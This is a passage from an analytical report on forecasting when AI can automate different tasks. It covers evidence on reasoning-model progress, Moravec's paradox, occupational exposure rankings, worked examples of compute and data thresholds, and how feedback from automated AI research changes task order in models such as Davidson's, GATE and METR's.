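Evidence on the speed of progress is available for 2026, but it is not measured in compute-equivalent gains. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress has sped up on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. On these three, reasoning models show a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. In Epoch AI's data to September 2026, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

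A fixed gain of 10× would have raised the line once without changing its slope. The steeper slope suggests that the value of the new paradigm grew as developers put more into it. But the series for models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the two trends mostly cover different years. Developers also began to use much more runtime compute in the same few months, and its effect can't be separated from that of the new training using these trends alone.

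### Whether checkable tasks gain most

Reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt. A computer can score attempts in mathematics as easily as in software, but to score a short story, the developer has to pay a reader or rely on another model, which may judge it poorly. Tasks with checkable answers are therefore likely to gain most from this training.

The gains in mathematics and the absence of gains in fiction fit this expectation. OpenAI also reportedly found that o1-preview improved only minimally on GPT-4o in personal writing and editing. Epoch AI thinks the explanation is probably right in direction, but that it is still hard to predict how much a particular benchmark will benefit.

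Reasoning models gained almost nothing on GeoBench, even though a computer can compare a guessed location exactly with the true coordinates. Progress on WeirdML V2 didn't accelerate either, even though a model's code is scored automatically. Epoch AI suggests that weak image skills may hold models back on GeoBench, and that recent training has not focused on settings like WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a speed-up would be hard to detect. By contrast, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, even though the benchmark asks for creative, open-ended answers and GPT-4.5 probably had more training compute.

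So easy checking seems to make a large gain possible, but developers also have to choose to train on the task. They have concentrated on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and success is impressive or profitable, so the benchmark results don't cleanly separate ease of checking from effort. The two checkable benchmarks that developers probably neglected are the closest thing to a test, and their results suggest that effort matters a good deal.

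Benchmarks also tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, so the share of real work that gains little from reasoning training is probably higher than 10%. That share may fall, because developers are working on ways to train models on tasks that are hard to check. OpenAI used such techniques in its work on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Moravec's paradox as a forecast

Ease of checking is a recent way to predict which tasks will be automated first. Moravec's paradox is an older one. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that human perception and movement evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because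 people are new to it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, developed this into a forecast of task order. The argument runs as follows:

1. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify. Evolution must therefore have shaped how the brain learns, and left most of what it knows to experience.
2. By the age of 30, a brain has performed the equivalent of $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP. Frontier AI models use at least as much compute and far more data. Since people still do many things better, the brain must have better algorithms for those things.
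3. Evolution had time and reason to perfect those algorithms only for skills that are old and matter greatly for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving.
4. AI should therefore first reach tasks that depend on newer skills, especially where it can train on much more data than a person meets in a lifetime.

In the formula above, tasks that rely on old skills have high thresholds until someone finds better algorithms for them, and abundant data lowers the threshold. Erdil also suggests that if the best people are far better at a skill than the median person after equal training, evolution has probably not optimised that skill much, and AI should master it sooner.

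He expected early automation for the reasoning parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, novels, music and digital art, and large parts of remote management work. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because their work requires dexterity. Teaching and pharmacy don't require it, even though they are mostly done in person. The later speed-up in mathematics and programming fits this order, but the flat results on fiction fit it less well, at least for reasoning training. Less than two years have passed, and benchmark scores are only a rough guide to which jobs AI can do.

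Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, replies in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He imagines plotting every task by how hard it is for people and how hard it is for AI. Thousands of tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and many others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices. AI researchers find neither group interesting, so they notice only the tasks where people and machines differ. They would therefore see the pattern however difficulty for people relates to difficulty for AI.

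Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem for AI until performance rose sharply around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but needed faster chips. Narayanan says that early reasoning programs did well only in closed settings such as chess, and that open-ended reasoning requires common sense, which is hard for AI. There is also no quick, accurate way to check a lawyer's arguments. He concludes that the paradox has no predictive power. It has encouraged alarm about machine reasoning and false comfort about robotics, where a breakthrough could come at any time.

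The point about selection is a good answer to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is a weaker objection to Erdil, who says only that the two kinds of difficulty correlate weakly at best and treats evolution as one signal among several. For paid work, the selection problem can also be avoided by using the O\*NET database, which lists tasks without regard to what AI researchers find interesting. Someone could rate how old the skill behind each task is and how strongly evolution selected for it, then record when AI learns to do the task.

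Vision is a more serious difficulty for Erdil's version. Sight is one of the oldest and most heavily selected skills, yet image recognition began to improve rapidly a decade before ChatGPT. Abundant photographs could explain this, since in his account tasks with more data are automated earlier. But selection and data have opposite effects on timing, and without weights for each, the theory can explain almost any order after the fact. Until someone sets the weights in advance, a forecaster should use it to widen the range of plausible orders, not to choose one.

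### How earlier rankings of jobs fared

Economists have ranked jobs by their exposure to automation for more than a decade, so we can see whether the order changed when the technology did. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how susceptible occupations were to computerisation. As Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, they assumed that a programmer had to foresee each contingency and write the rules for it, which implied that computers would do best on problems with clear, measurable criteria for success. Deep learning removed the need for written rules. This changed the threshold for tasks like writing an essay from infinite to finite.

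*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) presented the most influential new ranking after ChatGPT appeared. Human annotators and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes at the same quality.

Several newer rankings correlate negatively with Frey and Osborne's. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), the rank correlation between a generative-AI exposure index and their ranking is −0.58, where −1 would be a complete reversal. *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024) also reports a negative correlation and attributes it to Frey and Osborne's focus on routine work, whereas generative AI does more cognitive, non-routine work. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), Schaal had language models score about 19,000 tasks on four factors drawn from Erdil's account. The resulting ranking correlates at 0.72 with the one by Eloundou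 and colleagues and negatively with Frey and Osborne's. The agreement with Eloundou and colleagues is not independent support for Erdil, because language models did the scoring for both rankings and neither records what AI has automated.

Part of the reversal comes from a change in what is measured. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Frey and Osborne's figure is the chance that a whole job can be automated, while newer measures are closer to the share of its tasks that AI can help with.

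Other old rankings still agree with newer ones. The *Nine Raters* index correlates at 0.80 with one that Edward Felten and colleagues published in 2021, before ChatGPT. Their method linked ten applications of AI, including language modelling, to the human abilities that jobs require, so it depended less on any single paradigm. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) kept only the language-modelling part, and its ranking correlated at 0.979 with the old one. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions use the same survey of how applications relate to abilities.

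A ranking should also match what people do with AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.70 between the ranking by Eloundou and colleagues and observed exposure to Anthropic's models across 756 occupations. But this compares a ranking of what language models can help with to the use of language models, so it can't show whether the order would hold under a different training method.

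Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to rank work by how well it suits reinforcement learning. They had a language model score 17,951 O\*NET tasks, giving zero to any that needs a physical body, which removed 43.9% of them. The model scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easily someone can check the result, simulate the setting and give frequent feedback. Averages of these scores give each occupation an index from 0 to 100.

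Across all tasks, this index correlates at 0.912 with the main measure from Eloundou and colleagues. Most of that agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both. Among tasks that don't need a body, the correlation is 0.379 with the main measure and −0.102 with the human annotators' version.

| Higher for reinforcement learning than for language-model exposure | Lower |
|---|---|
| power plant operators | musicians |
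| railroad conductors | chief executives |
| air traffic controllers | microbiologists |

Power plant operators write little, but their instruments quickly show whether a decision was right. Chief executives work mostly with words, but it is hard to simulate their decisions or agree on whether they were good. The index ranks data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks highest, whose work follows rules and has checkable results. Frey and Osborne used a similar criterion in 2013 because clear criteria helped programmers write rules, but such criteria now matter because developers can use them to give rewards in training.

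The index is a prediction about trainability, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet checked it against actual automation. The scores from three language models gave occupation rankings with correlations of 0.97, but the models may share the same mistakes. The zeros for physical work reflect a decision to consider only training in software. Developers also train robots in simulation, with uneven results, so a forecast shouldn't treat these zeros as infinite thresholds.

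### A method that may or may not arrive

A forecast that allows for a new training method needs a probability that the method will arrive, as well as a threshold. Suppose training compute starts at $10^{28}$ FLOP and grows by 1 OOM a year. Task X needs $10^{30}$ FLOP. Task Y needs $10^{34}$ with present methods but only $10^{29}$ with a new method, which has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it arrives. The new method doesn't change what X needs.

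Compute reaches X's threshold in year 2 and Y's old threshold in year 6. It reaches Y's new threshold in year 1, so from then on Y only has to wait for the method. The chance that the method has arrived by year $t$ is $1 - 0.9^t$:

| Year | Method has arrived | Y is automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% |
| 6 | 47% | 100% |

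There is a 19% chance that Y is automated before X or in the same year. The new method has a 53% chance of not arriving by year 6, in which case the old method automates Y that year. Y is automated in year 4.7 on average, though year 6 is the most likely date. A forecast that used only the old thresholds would put Y in year 6 with certainty, and always after X.

If Y's old threshold were infinite, there would be no date by which Y was certain to be automated. The chance that it had not been automated would be 35% after ten years and 12% after twenty, and extra compute would not reduce that chance.

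Faster growth in compute makes a change of order less likely. At 2 OOMs a year, compute reaches X's threshold after one year, so the new method has a 10% chance of arriving before then. At half an OOM a year, compute takes four years to reach the threshold, and the chance rises to 34%. If growth in compute slows while research continues, a forecaster should trust the old order less.

Whether Y can overtake X also depends on how much the new method helps. In this example it cuts Y's requirement by 5 OOMs, but the central estimate for reasoning training is 1 OOM and the top of the range is 2. A gain of 1 OOM would bring Y forward only to year 5, and a gain of 2 only to year 4, both still behind X. Larger gains are possible where the old method was hopeless, but the benchmark comparisons can't measure them reliably. Epoch AI notes that a very large gain implies a conventional training run that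 nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

The 10% is an assumption, and there is little evidence for any particular figure. Erdil gives one way to estimate the chance of finding algorithms as good as the brain's. He assumes that the compute needed for the search lies between what researchers have already spent and $10^{45}$ FLOP, a rough physical limit on what evolution could have used, with every OOM equally likely. If total spending on the search grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers 3 of the 15 or more OOMs, which he rounds to a 20% chance and then halves because the model may be wrong. Spread over five years, that is about 2% to 4% a year.

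Those figures are for algorithms that match the brain on every cognitive task. A method that helps with one task should appear more often. Deep learning took off around 2012, generative models replaced it as the focus of the field around 2020, and reasoning training followed in 2024. That is three changes in fourteen years, or about one every five years. If half of such changes made a large difference to a given task, the chance of such an improvement would be about 10% a year. This estimate is rough because it rests on three events and depends on what counts as a new paradigm.

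The arrival of a method also affects many tasks at once. Suppose a hundred tasks had the same thresholds as Y. By year 2 there would be a 19% chance that AI could do all hundred and an 81% chance that it could do none, so the average of 19 tasks would never be the actual number. Drawing a separate arrival date for each task would give a smooth curve and miss the jump, so the simulation should draw one date for the method and apply it to every task the method helps.

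## Calculating dates and testing them against a different task order

Once every task has a requirement for each input, the dates follow from arithmetic. Take five invented tasks, with requirements in OOMs above today's level:

| Task | Compute needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 0.5 |

AI needs both amounts, so a task falls (AI becomes able to do it) on the later of its two crossing dates. D could be a delicate manual job, for which developers would have to collect a hundred times today's recordings. E could be a kind of hard mathematics that takes 100,000 times today's compute but only about three times today's data. Compute grows by 1 OOM a year, and data grow at one of three rates:

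| Data growth (OOMs a year) | A | B | C | D | E | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | year 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 0.25 | year 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 | A, C, B, E, D |
| 0.125 | year 1.6 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 5 | A, C, E, B, D |

At the fastest rate of data growth, no task waits for data after its compute has arrived, so a compute-only forecast with thresholds of 1 to 5 OOMs gets every date right. If data growth halves, the forecast still gets the first date right, but it puts the third of the five dates a year too early and the last three years too early. If data growth halves again, the forecast is about seven months too early for the first date and eleven years too early for the last.

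The forecaster can tell from the requirements alone which tasks might change places. In seven of the ten pairs, one task needs at least as much of both inputs as the other, so their regions are nested and the order is safe. That leaves B and C, B and E, and D and E. B waits for data until year $1/g$, where $g$ is data growth, and C's compute arrives in year 3. B therefore falls after C when $1/g$ is more than 3, or when data grow less than a third as fast as compute. The same reasoning gives the other two:

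| Pair | The order reverses when data growth is below |
|---|---|
| D and E | 0.4 × compute growth |
| B and C | 0.33 × compute growth |
| B and E | 0.2 × compute growth |

Only the ratio matters. If a recession halved the growth of both inputs, every date would double and the order would stay the same.

### Order and timing

The automated share at date $t$ is the total weight of the tasks that have fallen by then:

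$$\text{share}(t) = \sum_{i:\, T_i \le t} w_i$$

When each task has a weight of 20%, the automated share depends only on how many tasks have been automated. If B and C swap dates, that number stays the same in every year. Swapping dates between tasks therefore never changes the automated share, provided the tasks have equal weight, cost the same to run and have no influence on AI progress.

In the table, slower data growth reordered the tasks and delayed full automation, but the delay comes entirely from the change in the set of dates, from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 3, 4, 5, 8. If the forecaster assigns the new dates in the old task order, so that A falls in year 1, B in 3, C in 4, D in 5 and E in 8, the automated share in every year is the same as with the new order.

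A forecast that mislabels the tasks could therefore be good enough for estimating how much work AI can do, but not for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular job.

The result doesn't hold when tasks have unequal weights. For example, B might have 40% of the weight and the others 15% each. With data growing at 0.25, C is automated in year 3 and B in year 4, so the automated share in year 3 is 30%. If the two exchanged dates, it would be 55%. The curves meet again in year 4, when both tasks have been automated. Davidson's measure weights tasks by economic value, so it is sensitive to such exchanges.

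Differences in runtime compute between tasks don't affect the share of tasks automated, but they do change how much AI can produce. Suppose an AI worker needs one chip for task B and ten for task C. Ten thousand chips then supply 10,000 AI workers if B is automated first, but only 1,000 if C is. In GATE, tasks count equally in production, but tasks later in the order need more runtime compute. Swapping two tasks' automation dates would therefore change output in GATE, though the model's single scale doesn't allow such a swap.

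When AI labour is plentiful, there is a simple formula for what the share does to output. Davidson gives the largest possible boost from automating a share $f$ of tasks as

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)^{\,1-1/\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is negative and measures how far plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another. His best guess of −0.5 makes the exponent 3. Automating two of the five tasks could then raise output up to 4.6 times, and it makes no difference which two. The formula assumes that people move freely to the tasks that remain. If they can't, the exponent drops by one and the same two tasks give at most 2.8 times.

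### When AI research is one of the tasks

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because AI may take over AI research. Suppose data growth stays at 0.25 until AI can do the research task, after which compute and data both grow twice as fast. If research becomes automatable in year $s$, a task that would have become automatable in a later year $T$ now does so in year $(s+T)/2$, because the remaining wait halves.

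| Research is task | Research falls in year | Last task falls in year | Years from 20% to 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| E | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Now it matters which task gets which date. The five cases start from the same set of dates and differ only in where research comes in the task order, yet the last date varies by 3.5 years.

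The two effects can still be measured separately. If research is task B and data grows at 0.5, research is automated in year 2 and the last task in year 3.5. With data growing at 0.25, the last task is automated in year 6, 2.5 years later. If research had stayed second under the new dates, it would have been automated in year 3 and the last task in year 5.5. So the later dates account for 2 years of the delay, and research losing second place to C accounts for the other half year.

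Feedback can also reorder the tasks, if it speeds up one input more than the other. Let research be task A, which falls in year 1:

| What grows twice as fast after year 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Compute only | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Data only | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Both | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 |

Doubling compute growth alone doesn't change the last date, although AI automates C and E much sooner. Doubling data growth alone brings the last date forward by three years and restores the original order. Automated researchers who write better training code are closer to the second row. If they also design simulators, or earn money that pays for demonstrations, they move towards the fourth row.

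Cunningham and colleagues describe a case like the second row, in general terms. They separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter to the economy. Progress on the narrow ones can speed up further progress on them while the broad ones lag, for example because data limit them. The researchers think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and expect it mostly in work whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics.

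### How strong the feedback is

A permanent doubling of both growth rates is a strong assumption. METR's simplified forecasting model gives a way to see how strong. It sets the output of AI research, $R$, to

$$R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}$$

where $L$ is human labour, $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and $C$ is compute. As in Davidson's model, automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each of the rest, but labour is only part of what research needs. The ranges in the model put $\alpha$ between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 0.25, doubling research output through labour alone takes 16 times the labour per remaining task, which means automating about 94% of research. At 0.35 it takes about 86%.

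In the same model, the boost also fades because each software improvement is harder to find than the last. A one-off doubling of research output therefore speeds up progress only for a while, and research output has to keep rising to keep progress fast. Chip factories and data collection don't respond to automation in the model either, since compute follows a path set in advance.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute from outside. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

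1. the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster, which they put at about 1;
2. the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which nobody has measured well;
3. the effect of better algorithms on the index, which they put at about 6.5.

The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. For a rough comparison, they use Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

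On these numbers the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they expect the gain per point to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% average includes the weaker early models, so it may already understate the current figure. The estimate of 6.5 assumes that compute and algorithms enter as a simple product, and the LSTM experiments are evidence against this.

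Even a strong loop can stall if AI improves only one part of the training process, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training has two steps that each take half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for the second step by a factor of a hundred. The total falls by almost half and can't fall much further, because the first step still needs as much compute as before. In the five-task example, this saving is equivalent to about 0.3 OOMs of compute, which brings forward a task that is waiting for compute by roughly four months. It doesn't bring forward B or D at the slower data rates.

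### What published sensitivity analyses vary

Davidson found that a wider effective FLOP gap brings full automation sooner if the requirement for full automation stays fixed. The wider gap lowers the requirements for early tasks, so AI starts to speed up its own development earlier.

The example shows the effect if we drop data and make research the middle task. With compute thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, research is automated in year 3 and the last task in year 4. With thresholds of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, research is automated in year 4 and the last task in year 4.5. With the wider spacing, the last task is automated half a year earlier, even though the interval between the first and last tasks is 3 years instead of 1.5.

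METR found the opposite effect. In its model, the more effective compute it takes to go from automating 50% of AI research to automating 73%, the later 99% automation arrives. The increase needed ranges from about 4.5 times to 67 times. The two results are compatible because the forecasters hold different things fixed. METR starts from an estimate of how much research AI could already do in January 2026, so wider spacing moves the later thresholds further away. In the example, fixing the first threshold at 1 and doubling the spacing gives thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the last task is automated in year 7 instead of year 4. Anyone who quotes a result about the gap should therefore state which end is held fixed.

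Davidson's finding also depends on why the gap is wide. Suppose research is task C, and the forecaster lowers data growth from 0.5 to 0.25 after learning that the late tasks are short of data. The interval from the first task to the last grows from 3 years to 4.5, and the last date moves from year 4 to year 5.5. So a longer interval can come with an earlier finish or a later one. His rule covers only the earlier finish, because it assumes that whatever widens the gap does not change the other inputs.

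Davidson also ranked parameters by how much they affect takeoff speed, moving each from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The requirement for full automation came first, followed by the gap, the penalty for adding researchers in parallel, and the returns to software research. The fifth was how much easier research and development is to automate than the rest of the economy. It is the only one of the five that changes the order of tasks, because it moves research as a block ahead of other work.

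Task order could still matter a lot despite ranking fifth, because the rank depends partly on how wide a range he allowed for each parameter, and varying one at a time hides interactions. In the five-task example, the effect of moving research from second to third in line depends on data growth. When data growth is 0.5, the last date moves from 3.5 to 4. When it is 0.25, B and C have changed places, so the same relabelling of research moves the last date from 6 to 5.5.

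Davidson's simulations give a rough estimate of the effect. The median interval in his random draws was about two years shorter than his best-guess interval. About one of those years comes from the smaller gap in the draws, and the other from easier automation of research. The simulated intervals vary by much more than two years, from 0.8 years at the 10th percentile to 12.5 at the 90th.

For research tasks alone, the median interval was 4.3 years. In these simulations, AI has often already automated much of AI research by the time it can readily automate 20% of the general economy, so most of the slow early crossing happens before the interval for the economy starts.

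He also reran the simulations with a median requirement for full automation of about $10^{31}$ effective FLOP instead of $10^{36}$. The median interval dropped from 2.9 years to 1.7, and full automation arrived about ten years sooner at the median. Lowering every threshold shortened the interval about as much as moving research forward did.

GATE has no counterpart to the research task. Its software and hardware research is funded by spending, and AI contributes only by raising the output that supplies the funds. The size of the FLOP gap mainly sets the pace of automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with GATE's default settings, the world economy may already grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. For growth above 30%, AI must be able to do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.

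Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions to the model. Firms captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how far automation could go, and displaced workers could not change tasks. At 40% automation, the simulated economy still grew by 12% a year, about as fast as East Asian economies at their peak. Potlogea and Ho consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and treat the model's outputs as qualitative lessons.

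All these results concern how many tasks AI can do, not which ones, because GATE's tasks count equally in production and are automated in a fixed order. If the 30% of tasks that AI can do were each worth much less than the other tasks, growth would be slower at the same count, and none of the settings Potlogea and Ho report would show this.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model comes closer to testing task order, at least within AI research. Its milestones have a fixed order, from the Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the research taste of the best human, and eventually to superintelligence. But a user can vary how far research taste lags behind coding, and the second stage, which ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, goes faster if research taste is already good when coding is automated.

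The forecasters now put their median date for full coding automation about three to five years later than in their April 2025 model, mainly because they improved how they represent the feedback loop from automating AI research. New evidence about AI systems contributed less to the change.

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He allows for data shortages in his date for the Automated Coder. They could also lengthen the interval after it, as they do for D in the example, but he doesn't list them among his reasons for adjusting these odds.

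Their most sensitive setting describes whether each doubling in the length of coding task that AI can complete is easier than the one before. According to METR, changing it could move the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model, written by Thomas Kwa, drops this setting and merges coding with research taste, but still gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. Kwa takes this as a sign that the conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. He estimates that only a combination of steeply diminishing returns and very slow automation would push the date past 2036.

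The agreement between those two models is reassuring about their shared structure. Kwa also lists ways progress could stall, including slower growth in compute and labour and a lack of new approaches worth spending on. But neither model has a parameter for data growth, so their sensitivity analyses can't show what halving it would do.

| Model | Varies how far apart thresholds are, or how high | Varies the order of tasks |
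|---|---|---|
| Davidson | yes: the requirement for full automation and the gap | only by moving research ahead of everything else |
| GATE | yes: the same two quantities | no |
| AI Futures Project | yes: how fast each step in coding gets easier | only between coding and research taste |
| METR | yes: how much effective compute further automation takes | no |

Nobody in this group has published a model run in which ordinary economic tasks change order. Existing estimates of the time from partial to full automation therefore reflect uncertainty about the height and spacing of thresholds, but very little about the order in which tasks are automated.

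### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster can add the missing test without building a model of the whole economy. The steps below assume a list of tasks, each with a weight, a running cost and a note on whether it contributes to AI progress.

1. Draw each task's requirements from a range. Tasks that share a source of error should share part of the draw. If the forecaster has underestimated the demonstrations needed for one manual job, the others are probably too low as well.
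2. Draw the input paths, meaning the growth of compute, data and algorithms, along with one arrival date for each new training method.
3. Throw out draws that imply AI can already do tasks it visibly can't. Davidson discarded those in which AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research.
4. Step forward year by year. When a research task falls, change the growth rates from that year on, and recalculate the remaining dates.
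5. Count the pairs of tasks whose order differs from a reference run, such as one based on compute thresholds alone.
6. Repeat the run with the same set of dates but with research back in its reference position. The difference between the two last dates is the effect of order.
7. Report the first, median and last dates across tasks, each with its range across draws, and the share of draws in which the order changed.

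Independent draws in the second step can exaggerate how often tasks change order. Davidson assumed that spending on different parts of AI tends to rise together. If spending on data follows spending on compute, the ratio of their growth rates stays fairly steady and tasks seldom change order. If the two compete for one budget, a surge in chip spending could leave little money for data collection, and tasks would change order more often. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and they included it in their list of numbers that companies could publish.

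This small example has nine equally likely draws, which combine the three data growth values used so far with a requirement of 1, 2 or 3 OOMs of extra data for task D. Task B is research, and automating it doubles both growth rates. The reference order is A, B, C, D, E, and tasks automated at the same time don't count as reversed.

| Data growth | Data D needs | Median date, no feedback | Last date, no feedback | Reversed pairs | Last date with feedback | Last date if research stays second |
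|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.125 | 3 | 5 | 24 | 3 | 16 | 14 |

The task order changes in seven of the nine draws. Before feedback, the first date falls between year 1 and year 1.6 and the median date between year 3 and year 5, while the last date ranges from year 5 to year 24. Uncertainty about data affects almost entirely the end of the forecast, and a single average date would hide that.

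With feedback, the middle draw puts the last date in year 6, compared with 5.5 if research had stayed second in the order. This half-year delay disappears when data grow quickly and lengthens to two years at the slowest rate. At that rate, research doesn't have the data it needs until year 8, and by then three other tasks have been automated without its help.

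## Deciding whether to keep a threshold distribution

After counting the reversed pairs, a forecaster still has to decide what to publish. Most compute-centric forecasts reduce to one curve, the threshold distribution. This curve can mean three different things, and whether to keep it depends partly on which one the forecaster intends.

### What the curve can mean

The curve may describe a fixed property of tasks, which is how Davidson treats the effective FLOP gap. His definition doesn't mention a budget or a supply of data, so the gap should be the same in every scenario. That is true only if the automation regions are nested and effective compute is the scale that orders them.

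The curve may instead summarise one input path. The forecaster runs a scenario with any number of inputs and records the effective compute on the day AI can first do each task. If no input shrinks and compute keeps growing, each task that AI becomes able to do gets exactly one threshold. These thresholds are correct for that scenario and for any other that passes through the same combinations of inputs at a different speed, but they may be wrong for other scenarios. If compute stands still while data grow, a task may have no threshold, because AI may fail at it one day and manage it the next with the same compute.

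The curve may instead express a forecaster's uncertainty, as Cotra's 2020 distribution does. It spreads probability over a single quantity, the compute needed to train a transformative system, and doesn't address which tasks are automated first.

Suppose a curve rises in a straight line, on a log scale, from 0% at $10^{32}$ effective FLOP to 100% at $10^{36}$. If the curve describes a spread across tasks, AI with $10^{34}$ can do half of them, and Davidson's formula gives a boost to output of up to eight times. If the curve describes uncertainty about one threshold that all tasks share, then AI with $10^{34}$ is equally likely to be able to do everything or nothing, and neither outcome gives an eightfold boost.

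### Mixing the meanings

A forecaster who averages over uncertainty and then treats the result as a spread across tasks will make the transition look too slow. Suppose the gap is certainly 4 OOMs, but the curve might start at $10^{30}$, $10^{32}$ or $10^{34}$. The average of the three curves starts to rise at $10^{30}$ and reaches 100% only at $10^{38}$, an apparent gap of 8 OOMs. If effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, it takes 16 years to cross that gap, but only 8 years to cross the gap in any of the three possible curves.

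Davidson avoids this error by drawing a requirement and a gap for each simulation and measuring the crossing time within that simulation. This keeps the spread across tasks separate from his uncertainty about that spread. But every draw uses the same single scale, so the width of his results doesn't include any doubt about that scale.

*GATE* combines all three meanings in one formula. The requirement for full automation is the central estimate from Cotra's distribution, which originally expressed uncertainty. The point where the curve starts to climb is read off a projected compute path. Erdil and colleagues note that several studies expect a lot of automation within a decade, and that a decade on current trends adds 5 OOMs of compute, bringing the total to about $10^{30.5}$. The simulation then treats both numbers as fixed properties of tasks.

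It also applies them to a very different spending path. Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE*, reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the current level, and that with default settings the model immediately puts 20% of world output into AI development. If the progress those studies expected depends on data that people will collect over the decade, this spending brings forward the automation but not the data. Epoch AI calls the spending figure unrealistic and advises against treating the outputs as precise predictions. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* still led with the default run's 23% growth in 2027.

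GATE has an optional setting for uncertainty, which covers only whether and where automation levels off. The simulated planner starts with several candidate curves, five by default. They all follow the same line at first, and all but one level off before full automation. As compute grows, the planner discards the candidates that no longer fit. Every candidate depends on compute alone, so if a data shortage made automation fall behind, the planner could only conclude that automation had hit a permanent ceiling.

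### When compute leaves the path

The five-task example shows how large the error can get. With compute growing by 1 OOM a year and data by 0.25, tasks A to E fall in years 1, 4, 3, 8 and 5. Because compute grows by exactly 1 OOM a year, those numbers are also the thresholds that a forecaster would read off this path, in OOMs above today's level. Now let a burst of investment double compute growth to 2 OOMs a year while data growth stays at 0.25:

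| Task | Threshold read off the old path (OOMs) | Forecast date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | year 0.5 | year 0.8 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

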